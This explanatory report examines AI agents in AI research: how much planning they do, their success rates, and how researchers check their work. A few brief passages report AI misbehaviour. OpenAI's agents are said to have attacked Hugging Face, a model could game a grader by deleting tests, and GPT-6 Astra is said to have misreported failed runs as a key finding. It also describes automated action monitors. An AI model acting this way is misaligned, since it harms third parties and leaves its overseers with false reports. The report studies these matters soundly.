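When an agent does help with planning, it may write very little text for it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare four possible experiments, and the agent writes a 600-token comparison. The researcher picks one. The agent then writes 5,000 tokens of code, 4,000 tokens of commands and notes while fixing faults, and 2,400 tokens of updates during the run. Planning makes up 5% of these 12,000 tokens, although it determined what the rest were for. If the agent had to write the code three times, the total would rise to 22,000 tokens and the share of planning would fall below 3%, even though the researcher and the agent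 had divided the planning in the same way.

Anthropic's 2025 method would have produced a different result for the same session, because it labelled whole transcripts and allowed several labels for each. The session could have counted fully as both planning and implementing a feature. Planning could therefore reach 10% by Anthropic's method and remain minimal by OpenAI's even if people at the two companies worked in the same way. Anthropic's planning category also included code design, which probably belongs to the design phase in Epoch AI's classification, separate from decisions about what to work on.

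Work on a task can also grow rapidly while its share of tokens stays small. Johnston and colleagues found that monthly output for OpenAI's median researcher grew more than fiftyfold. If planning had stayed at 1% of tokens during that growth, agents would have been writing over fifty times as much about plans.

Counting decisions avoids some of these problems. In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code sessions, agents made about 30% of the planning decisions, but many of these concerned how to approach a single task, and not all the users were researchers.

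Even so, counting alone probably doesn't explain the low share in OpenAI's data. OpenAI says people still choose what the company researches and which findings deserve follow-up, and make the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. The company wrote this soon after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it had reason to reassure the public about human control. But its researchers' complaints about the agents' judgment support its account.

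### MiniMax's reinforcement-learning team

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their whole research organisations, while MiniMax (2026) describes one team's daily routine in the March announcement of its M2.7 model. The team works on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. An internal version of M2.7 built the harness through which researchers use the agent.

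A researcher starts by discussing an idea for an experiment with the agent. The agent helps review the literature, tracks a preset specification, moves the data into place and launches the experiment. It then monitors the run, reads logs, finds bugs, analyses metrics and fixes code. It also submits changes for merging and runs smoke tests, which are quick checks that a program works at all. People join only for critical decisions and discussions. According to MiniMax, this work could previously have required several researchers from different teams.

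MiniMax says the agent handles 30–50% of the workflow but does not explain how it arrived at this figure. The percentage could refer to steps, working hours or the proportion of experiments that need no human help. It seems low given MiniMax's description, in which the agent does almost everything between the idea and the final decision. People may still do many of the steps themselves on most days, or discussing ideas may take up half the work. MiniMax may also have described the routine at its best, since this is a product announcement.

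MiniMax gave M2.7 more freedom in another project, in which the agent worked alone for over 100 rounds to improve a model's performance at programming. In each round it studied failures, planned and made a change to the software around the model, ran an evaluation, and decided whether to keep or reverse the change. One useful change was an instruction to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it in one. Performance on MiniMax's internal evaluation sets rose by 30%. MiniMax did not report whether it measured this gain on tasks that the agent had not used to choose its changes. If the agent had used the same tasks, the improvement on new ones may be smaller.

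The agent in this project decided what to try next, a decision researchers usually keep for themselves. It could because people had already set the goal, and an evaluation after each round showed whether a change had helped. Choosing between two research programmes has no comparable test. People therefore seem willing to hand over decisions, as well as labour, when they can measure the results quickly.

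### The division by phase

Together, the accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and MiniMax give a rough division of labour for each of Epoch AI's phases. A task counts as shared when an agent does much of the work while a person directs it closely. Placing a task is partly a matter of judgment, because the companies use different categories and some of Anthropic's examples date from 2025. The evidence is thinnest for communication.

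| Phase | Mostly handed over | Shared | Mostly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Keeping or reversing a change on the basis of a score | Choosing an approach to a single task | Research priorities; which ideas to pursue; whether to scale, pause or deploy |
| Design | Keeping track of a fixed specification | Literature review; discussing ideas; designing code | Designs that depend on taste or organisational context |
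| Build | Throwaway scripts; self-contained components; charts | New features in important code | Conceptually difficult code; edits that are quicker by hand |
| Run | Launching and monitoring experiments; routine troubleshooting | Repairs to shared pipelines | Approval to deploy a repair |
| Analyse | Reading logs; calculating metrics | Finding patterns in results | Judging which results to pursue |
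| Communicate | Documentation; submitting code for merging | No clear example | Discussions about critical decisions |

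## How often do agents succeed, and where do they fail?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Over the same period, their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. Agents succeed far more often at some kinds of work than at others, and some of their failures look like good results.

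### How OpenAI estimates success

The estimates come from tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated as part of their work. OpenAI labelled the sessions for its September report with a model it calls an agentic classifier. For each task, the model estimates how long a person would have needed, judges whether the agent succeeded and counts the interventions.

In the learning-rate project described earlier, the agent produced a useful comparison only after the researcher told it to use the same three peak rates for both schedules. The classifier would probably label this a success with an intervention, so it would not count toward the 46% of tasks that agents completed alone. The other 54% includes tasks that succeeded after a correction as well as complete failures.

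In roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents completed 20% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, for example, they completed more than another 20% with help. This count doesn't measure how much help people gave, because telling an agent where to find a missing file and explaining why its whole approach is wrong each count as one intervention.

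In the same report, OpenAI said that its "research intern" could handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with an unaided success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI did not specify how often it must succeed. A researcher who gave it a day's work and left it alone would usually come back to an unfinished or faulty result.

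The September charts leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The missing tasks probably also differ from the rest, because a program that passes its tests leaves clear evidence of success, while a literature summary or an experiment proposal may not. The September rates therefore probably describe coding and troubleshooting better than analysis or design.

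OpenAI also left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This prevents a few heavy users from determining a result, but 50 sessions is still a small sample. If the true success rate were 46%, chance alone would often move the result by seven percentage points and occasionally by fourteen, so a small change from one month to the next may not reflect a real change in the success rate.

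The classifier's estimates of human time are another source of error. If the classifier overestimates how long a person would need for an easy task, that task may end up in the four-to-eight-hour group and raise the group's success rate.

### Success by kind of task

The kind of task seems to matter even more than its length. For August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 29% for building environments and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

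Monitoring gives an agent quick feedback. If it restarts a failed run, for example, it can soon see from the logs whether the restart worked.

Environments are the tasks and software in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. An environment for programming might contain a broken program, tools to repair it and a grader that awards points for a repair. Agents may find environments hard to build because a useless one can still run without producing an error message. For example, if the grader only checks whether the program's tests pass, the model can earn full points by deleting the tests.

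Code that serves models has to be fast as well as correct. A change might give the right answers when one person uses the model, but make the server run out of memory when a thousand people do. Testing for this requires the right chips and realistic traffic, which an agent may not have. The fault may also come from how several programs interact, so reading one file may not be enough to find it.

Task length could explain part of the gap between these kinds of work. If a typical monitoring task took a person half an hour and a typical change to the serving code took a full day, agents would probably succeed more often at monitoring, even with equal skill at both.

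### How the choice of tasks affects the success rate

OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate as well as on the agents' abilities, and researchers change what they delegate as agents improve. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better models and better delegation could both have contributed to the rise in success rates.

This invented example shows how misleading the overall rate can be. The first row covers spring, when researchers delegate 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. The other two rows show possible results for the autumn.

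| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 60 tasks, 60% succeed | 40 tasks, 10% succeed | 40% |
| Autumn: better agents, harder tasks | 30 tasks, 70% succeed | 70 tasks, 20% succeed | 35% |
| Autumn: same agents, easier tasks | 90 tasks, 60% succeed | 10 tasks, 10% succeed | 55% |

In the second row, agents have improved at both easy and hard tasks, but the overall success rate falls because researchers now trust them with more hard ones. In the third row, the rate rises by 15 points even though agents have not improved, because researchers have stopped giving them work they usually fail at.

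Holding the mix of tasks constant solves this problem. With the spring mix of 60 easy and 40 hard tasks, the better agents would succeed 50% of the time, which correctly shows an improvement from 40%. OpenAI partly controls for the mix by grouping tasks by how long they would take a person, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

The growth in monitoring during 2026 could have raised the overall success rate a lot, because agents succeed at monitoring more often than at other tasks. If their success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for everything else, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of tasks would raise overall success from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring's actual shares of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks may be quite different, since few monitoring tasks may be that long.

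Still, agents almost certainly improved. OpenAI's researchers gained access to stronger models during 2026, and the success rate rose for both long and shorter tasks. But it is unclear how much of the doubling from 23% to 46% came from better agents. OpenAI could find out by giving new models a fixed sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March.

### Longer tasks and benchmark forecasts

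A typical task takes three hours in the shorter group and six in the longer one. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply about 21% (0.46 × 0.46) on six-hour tasks. OpenAI's estimate for the longer group is much higher, at 35%. Agents may recover from many of their mistakes, or researchers may delegate long tasks only when they look especially suitable. The time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for an agent.

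If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, it also rises slowly as they get shorter, so agents still fail at many short tasks. Naam (2026) examined this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* using time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. METR popularised the measure with tests on a fixed set of tasks, and forecasters have extrapolated the trend in time horizons.

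Naam used benchmark results to put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. The central estimate from OpenAI's internal data was only about twelve minutes, and the estimate from Google's was about nine. The benchmark figure was 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google estimate.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks roughly agree with the twelve-minute figure. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate from 46% to 35%, which cut the odds of success by 37%, from 0.85 to 0.54. If the same relationship holds for shorter tasks, agents would succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about two hours and twenty minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about seventeen minutes. Two data points are a weak basis for a curve, but seventeen minutes is much closer to twelve minutes than to 26.7 hours.

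Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark the answers. In real work, a researcher's request may leave out a requirement that everyone on the team knows, or depend on a dataset that someone moved last week.

The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The benchmark figure is an estimate converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Some delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15% are, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its horizon will look very short even if it rarely fails at feasible tasks. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its agents may be more reliable than those at OpenAI and Google.

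For a research group, the practical difference between a 50% and an 80% success rate is large. At 50%, a researcher has to be ready to redo about half of the tasks. Even at 80%, an agent will complete five tasks in a row only about a third of the time, unless it or a person corrects its mistakes along the way.

### What goes wrong

The ten researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report described agents producing unusable data, making invalid assumptions in analyses and proposing poor code.

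The consequences of an agent's mistake depend on when someone notices it. If the data are in the wrong format, the next program will probably stop with an error message. If the format is right but half the examples have the wrong label, training will continue and produce a worse model, and the researcher may blame the training method. Poor code can also pass its tests but make later changes harder.

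An invalid assumption in an analysis is especially hard to notice. When a program crashes, the error message usually gives the line where it failed, but an analysis with a wrong assumption still produces a number, a chart and a fluent explanation. Nothing in the output distinguishes it from a correct analysis, so someone has to question the method or repeat the work to find the error. People are less likely to do this when they get the result they hoped for.

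Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment evaluating other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the maximum amount of text each model could write, too low, so 22% of runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A mistake like this can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example, one model answers 80% of questions correctly when it has enough room to finish, and another answers 65%. The better model writes more before it answers, so 35% of its runs reach the length limit, compared with 5% for the other. If the experiment counts unfinished runs as wrong, the better model scores 52% and the weaker one 62%. The calculations are correct, but a reader who sees only the final scores would choose the wrong model. Reading a few of the unfinished answers would reveal the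 problem.

Better models may make such mistakes rarer but harder to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 office and professional tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable output. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining information from several sources. Claude Fable 5 led the test but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so that percentage is out of date, but the shift toward subtler errors may well continue.

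Hidden errors can also inflate the success rates, because a classifier, like a person, may count a persuasive but invalid analysis as a success. OpenAI reduces this risk in its September charts by including only tasks whose outcome it could establish, but this excludes some of the work in which hidden errors are most likely.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, judging them by its employees' standards. The project grew out of an experiment by one researcher, Anson Ho, reported in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Ho gave the best agents of the time three tasks that people at the organisation had done, chosen with a bias towards his own work. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected agents to succeed at them by the end of the decade.

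In the larger October 2026 version of the test, six models attempted eleven realistic tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues graded the results against rubrics that listed the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

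Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with an average score of 65%. Hong and colleagues still considered every task a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put models 65% of the way to automating the work, since models may meet the easy requirements first. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

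A model can meet most of a task's requirements on average and still produce few or no acceptable results, because even a few mistakes can make a result unacceptable. If a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need about a 93% chance on each to have an even chance of meeting all ten. This calculation treats the requirements as independent, but in practice one misunderstanding can cause several failures.

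Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment or for learning a pattern from examples. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and asked it to design a new graphic. It produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

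Epoch AI and OpenAI measured different things, which may explain why this result sounds much worse than OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate and had months to learn what agents do well. Epoch AI chose tasks to represent its own work, including some that few people would currently give to an agent. It also required work that was ready to use. A researcher at OpenAI may be satisfied with a rough script that answers the question, and the classifier may count that as a success.

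Epoch AI's method also understates what agents can do in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once agents master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that agents fail. Restoring the chart-making task with a perfect score would raise the average only slightly, from 65% across eleven tasks to 68% across twelve, but it would change the number of acceptable results from zero to one.

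### When a low success rate is good enough

Delegating a task can save researchers time even when agents usually fail at it. For example, a researcher might spend 15 minutes writing the request and 20 minutes checking the result for a task that would take three hours by hand. If the agent fails, the researcher then does the whole task by hand. At a 46% success rate, delegating takes an average of 2 hours and 12 minutes of the researcher's time, which saves 48 minutes. At 25%, the rate for code that serves models, it still saves an average of 10 minutes. The researcher loses time on average only if the success rate is below about 19%.

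The result depends heavily on how long the check takes. If it takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, the agent has to succeed at least 42% of the time for delegation to save any time. However, a failed attempt often contains something useful, such as a working function or a list of relevant files, so the researcher may not have to start again.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher notices every failure. If one in ten of the results that pass the 20-minute check is wrong, and each missed error later takes eight hours to trace, delegation takes about 22 minutes longer per task on average. At a 46% success rate, this removes nearly half of the time saved.

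## How do researchers check what agents produce?

Researchers can check an agent's work by correcting one example before the agent does the rest, running a small case with a known answer, comparing the result with a trusted baseline, reading raw outputs, and having a second model review the code. Each check finds different mistakes, so an experiment that passes four of them can still be wrong.

### A good result from leaked data

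Suppose a researcher wants to know whether worked solutions from a mathematics forum would improve a small language model. An agent collects 20,000 solutions, trains the model on them and tests it on 1,000 questions. The team's current model answers 40% of these correctly. The agent reports that the new model answers 58% and says it found no test questions in the training data.

In this invented example, forum users had posted 300 of the test questions with their answers. The agent missed them because it searched for identical text, and the users had written fractions and line breaks differently. The new model memorised those answers and learned little else. Researchers call this contamination or leakage.

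| Test questions | Number | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also on the forum | 300 | 40% | 95% |
| Not on the forum | 700 | 40% | 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 58% |

On the 700 clean questions, the gain is two points, which could easily be chance. But the researcher has only the bottom row.

### What each check finds

The researcher first asks the agent to prepare a single solution for training. The agent puts the final answer before the reasoning, which would teach the model to guess first and explain afterwards. The researcher corrects the order, and the agent prepares the other 19,999 solutions in the corrected format. The check takes two minutes and keeps the same mistake out of all 20,000 solutions. It will almost certainly miss the leaked test questions, because only 1.5% of the solutions answer them and those solutions look like the rest.

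Next, the researcher tries the agent's new test script on a small case with a known answer. The current model should score 40%, and any other score would point to a fault in the script, such as marking "0.5" wrong when the answer key has "1/2". The script gives 40%, so the marking seems sound. The leak doesn't affect this check because the current model never trained on the forum posts.

For a fair baseline, the researcher has the agent train another model with the same settings on 20,000 solutions from the team's usual source. That model scores 41%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain, and the forum data looks even better. A researcher who remembers that earlier data changes raised scores by two or three points at most might become suspicious, but the baseline does not show what is wrong.

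Some experiments have more informative baselines. When Anthropic had agents study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, the floor was the weak model's own performance and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the two in a week, and the agents closed 97%. A score above the ceiling would have been a warning sign. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and researchers could not have learned this from any baseline within the experiment.

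Reading raw outputs exposes the leak. The new model correctly answers 225 questions that the current model got wrong, and 165 of those questions are leaked. If the researcher reads twenty of these answers, about fifteen will come from the forum. Several end with "hope this helps", and one refers to a diagram that isn't in the question. The researcher searches the training data for one of these odd sentences and finds the test question next to it.

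The researcher then asks for a search that ignores formatting. To check the search, the researcher plants ten reformatted test questions in a copy of the training data and confirms that the search finds all ten. On the real data, the search finds the 300 leaked questions.

Checking a small random sample of outputs usually reveals common faults but misses rare ones. A sample of twenty has an 88% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of all outputs, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects 1%. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, 22% of runs ended without an answer, so reading ten random runs would have had a 92% chance of turning up at least one such run.

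Finally, a second model reviews the code and finds nothing wrong, because the program reads the training and test questions from separate files and grades the answers correctly. The fault is in the data, where the two files overlap. To find it, the reviewer would need access to both files and a reason to compare them. If it also reads the agent's summary, it may accept the statement that there is no overlap.

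### Anthropic's test of automated review

A second model's review is still useful for ordinary bugs. Before Anthropic merges a change to its codebase, an automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past code and found that reviewing every change would have stopped about a third of the bugs that led to earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

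Anthropic's engineers had already missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them is more impressive than catching a third of all bugs. But the test covered only bugs that caused incidents on a website, which people tend to notice because pages fail to load and users complain. A bug in research code may only change a score by two points, leaving it plausible enough that nobody questions it.

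The test also covered mostly people's mistakes, since Anthropic describes Claude as catching what its engineers missed. When Claude both writes and reviews the code, it may review it with the same misunderstanding it had when writing it. Researchers could reduce this risk by having a different company's model review the code, or by giving the reviewer their original request without the coding agent's explanation of the code.

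The tool's value also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and the tool catches three of them but also flags 5% of the harmless changes. Engineers would then have to read about 53 warnings to find three bugs. In daily use, they may start to ignore the warnings if many are false alarms. A retrospective test wouldn't show this, because nobody has to read the warnings or decide which to believe.

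### The cost of checking and the cost of doing

One employee told Anthropic that Claude was "absolutely amazing" for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". This can be stated as a formula. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, delegation saves time on average only when

success rate > (time to write the request + time to check the result) ÷ time to do the task by hand.

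For the three-hour task in the previous section, with 15 minutes for the request and 20 for the check, the threshold was 35 ÷ 180, or about 19%. If the check took as long as the task, the threshold would be above 100%, and even a perfect agent would save no time unless the researcher skipped or shortened the check.

The results of troubleshooting are often easy to check. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. An engineer could check the answer in minutes by starting one job with the flag and one without it.

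Once a team has written a test for a piece of code, it can run that test on every later attempt with almost no extra effort. The agent can run the test too, and fix many of its mistakes before a person looks at the result.

Data analysis rarely comes with such a test, because the researcher does not know the right answer in advance. Suppose an agent concludes that a model does badly on long documents because its training data contained few of them. The researcher can easily count the long documents, but the cause might be that the test program cuts them short, or that the questions about them are harder. Ruling these out may require new experiments, which could take longer than the original analysis. Interpretation is even harder to check, because two competent researchers can disagree about what the same results mean.

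Tests also cover only the faults that someone thought of. In the forum experiment, all the code could have passed its tests, because nobody had written one for reformatted questions.

Anthropic's 2025 survey suggests that the effort of checking affects who benefits from agents. Most respondents spent somewhat less time on tasks when they used Claude, but some spent much more. Those who spent much more generally said they had to clean up Claude's code and work to understand code they hadn't written. Some of the extra time was well spent, for example on more thorough testing. Anthropic thinks the people who saved time may have been choosing tasks with results they could verify quickly, but it did not test this explanation.

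Nearly half of the academic scientists who answered an OpenAI survey also struggled to check AI output, according to *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. Liao and colleagues analysed messages from the same research programme and found that scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater scientific expertise, even within the same kind of task. Their measure of follow-up combines requests for checks with requests for clarification and revision, and it leaves out checks made outside ChatGPT, such as repeating a calculation by hand.

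### Approvals and interruptions

Researchers can also check an agent's work while it is in progress. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic published data on this in February 2026. The Decoder reports that new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the tool for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

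Anthropic attributes the increases in both automatic approval and interruption to users moving from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. On this explanation, users can interrupt more often without trusting the agent less. In the learning-rate project, the agent mistakenly lowered the peak rate for only one schedule. A new user who approves every action could refuse that change before it happened. An experienced user might let the agent run, notice the change in the log and interrupt it.

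The higher interruption rate therefore does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text, notes that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they learn the tool. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start than people who gave up after ten.

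Whether someone approves each of an agent's actions is a poor measure of how carefully they check its work. A person can approve forty actions without reading them, or let the agent run without asking for approval and then read every line it changed.

Anthropic concluded from its data that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. This may be sensible in research, because even if an agent can do an analysis correctly nine times out of ten, the researcher still needs a practical way to find the one it got wrong.

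Anthropic reports that its staff have been stepping in less. The average number of human turns in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025. By mid-2026, the rate at which staff corrected Claude, redirected it or took over in the middle of a task had been falling steadily for a year. This is compatible with experienced users interrupting more than new ones, because better models could reduce interruptions by both groups.

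Fewer corrections could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. Anthropic also reports rising success rates, which favours the first explanation. But a Claude model classifies sessions as successful partly by whether the user had to make corrections, so unnoticed errors would raise the success rate too.

### Checking several agents at once

Running several agents leaves less time to check each one. In OpenAI's November figures, agents ran for an average of nearly 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent eight hours a day checking would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent running time, and one who spent four hours would have about five. However, an agent that is only waiting for a training run needs little attention.

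The number of agents a researcher can properly check depends on how fast results arrive and how long each one takes to check. If four agents each deliver a result every 40 minutes, and a proper check takes 15 minutes, the researcher gets an hour of checking to do every 40 minutes. The researcher can let results pile up, run fewer agents or check less carefully. Checking less carefully is tempting because it causes no problems that day.

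Switching between agents takes time as well. A researcher who returns to a session after an hour has to remember what the agent was testing, which settings it had to keep fixed and what an earlier result had ruled out. Otherwise, the researcher can easily miss a wrong assumption. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Running several agents on one problem requires less switching, because the researcher has only one question to keep in mind. One researcher told Anthropic about running many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach. Conflicting answers show where to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In the forum experiment, five agents with the same data would probably all have reported a score near 58%.

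Some people already spend much of their working time checking what agents produce. One Anthropic employee estimated in 2025 that their work had shifted at least 70% towards reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Merged code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, so reading every line at the old speed would take eight times as long. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes. Reviewers also need skills that they may lose if they stop writing code themselves.

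When researchers don't have time to check everything equally, they can start with the results that other work depends on. For example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts that day and made further corrections later that month. In a machine-learning group, a faulty test script can do similar damage because the error affects every experiment that uses it. Checking the script for an hour may therefore be more useful than spreading that hour over twenty of its results.

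## Which of the agents' own choices do researchers accept?

Researchers accept most of the agents' choices about how to write code and where to look for a fault. They also let agents pick one experiment after another when a fixed score shows which changes helped. They have more reason to question an agent's interpretation of a result. OpenAI and Anthropic say that people still choose the research questions.

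### Five choices, ordered by reach

A choice has a long reach if a lot of later work depends on it. The learning-rate project described earlier includes examples at every level of reach.

| Choice | Example | Cost of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| How to write the code | Where to put the new schedule | Someone rewrites a function |
| How to find a fault | What to check first when the trial run fails | Minutes or hours |
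| Which variant to try next | Another peak rate | A few wasted runs |
| How to read a result | Whether a gap of 0.003 is a real gain | The team acts on a false finding |
| Which question to pursue | Whether to study schedules at all | Months of work |

Mistakes that affect less of the work are usually found sooner. A function in the wrong place may fail within minutes, while a team can take months to learn that it picked a poor research question. But a coding mistake can also have wide effects. An error in the script that scores a test, for example, affects every result the team gets from that test.

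A researcher who accepts an agent's choice may have read the code and approved it, skimmed it, or never opened the file. All three look the same in usage data, because the researcher didn't correct the agent in any of them. A low correction rate therefore shows that researchers let most choices stand, though they will have examined only some of them.

### How to write the code

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, the largest body of evidence on small choices, found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude took about eight actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, when people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

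Claude also did more per prompt for people who knew the subject. A model rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-level scale. A typical prompt from a novice led to five actions and about 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. Most of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. From novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and more than 400% before the adjustment.

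Experts may give agents more freedom because they expect to notice mistakes, but they may also leave agents fewer important choices. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce. The accountant has already made the main decisions, so Claude can work longer before it needs another decision. In that case, a long chain of actions is due more to a good instruction than to trust in the agent's judgment.

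The expertise rating depends partly on whether the person tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the person. Because someone who overrules Claude is more likely to be rated an expert, the ratings cannot be used to tell whether experts accept more of its choices than novices do. Accepting those choices does seem riskier for novices. Their sessions ended in verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with intermediate or higher expertise.

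The study does not separate machine-learning researchers from other users. Its largest occupational group covers most software jobs, followed by business and finance, and Anthropic could not infer an occupation in about 30% of sessions. The study also excluded non-interactive use, in which agents work without exchanges with a person. A research group that leaves agents running overnight probably accepts more of their choices without seeing them.

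Anthropic reports that many of its employees considered Claude's code worse than human-written code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agreed.

Agents make too many of these choices for people to approve each one. Anthropic analysed a billion agent decisions from August, and a person who spent one second on each would need almost 32 years. Software screens them instead. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sent the 50 or so most urgent to people. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they would normally let through a clumsy function or a badly chosen dataset.

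### How to find a fault

Anthropic's success rates come close to measuring acceptance, because a session counts as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. The most open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer does not know what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of them, Claude traced the unexplained crash of tens of thousands of training jobs to a debugging flag.

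An agent makes many choices when it searches for a fault, but few of them need the researcher's agreement. The agent guesses at a cause, tests the guess and tries another if it was wrong. If there are thirty settings to check and each test takes four minutes, even the worst order takes only two hours. The researcher can ignore the order and judge the agent by whether the fix works.

An agent's fix for a bug may deserve more attention than its search for the cause. An agent can stop a run from crashing by removing the training examples that trigger the crash. The model is then trained on different data, and a researcher who accepts the fix as routine may later compare that model with others trained on the full set.

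### Which variant to try next under a fixed score

Agents have the most freedom to choose experiments when people have fixed the goal and the score in advance. The agent proposes a change, runs it, looks at the score and decides what to try next. Nobody has to approve each attempt, because bad attempts can be rejected on their scores and waste only chip time. Fixed limits keep the comparison fair. In the learning-rate project, for instance, every run lasted five minutes, so a change could not score better just by training for longer.

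Anthropic runs a small test of this kind whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training runs will not speed up by nearly as much. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

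Anthropic gave more freedom to its automated alignment researchers, the agents that studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The table compares their project with the speed test and MiniMax's hundred-round programming experiment.

| Project | What people set | What the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | The starting code, the correctness checks and speed as the score | Which parts to rewrite, and how |
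| Supervising a stronger model | The problem and the scoring rubric | The hypotheses and every experiment |
| Improving MiniMax's programming agent | The goal and the evaluation after each round | Which failures to work on and which changes to keep |

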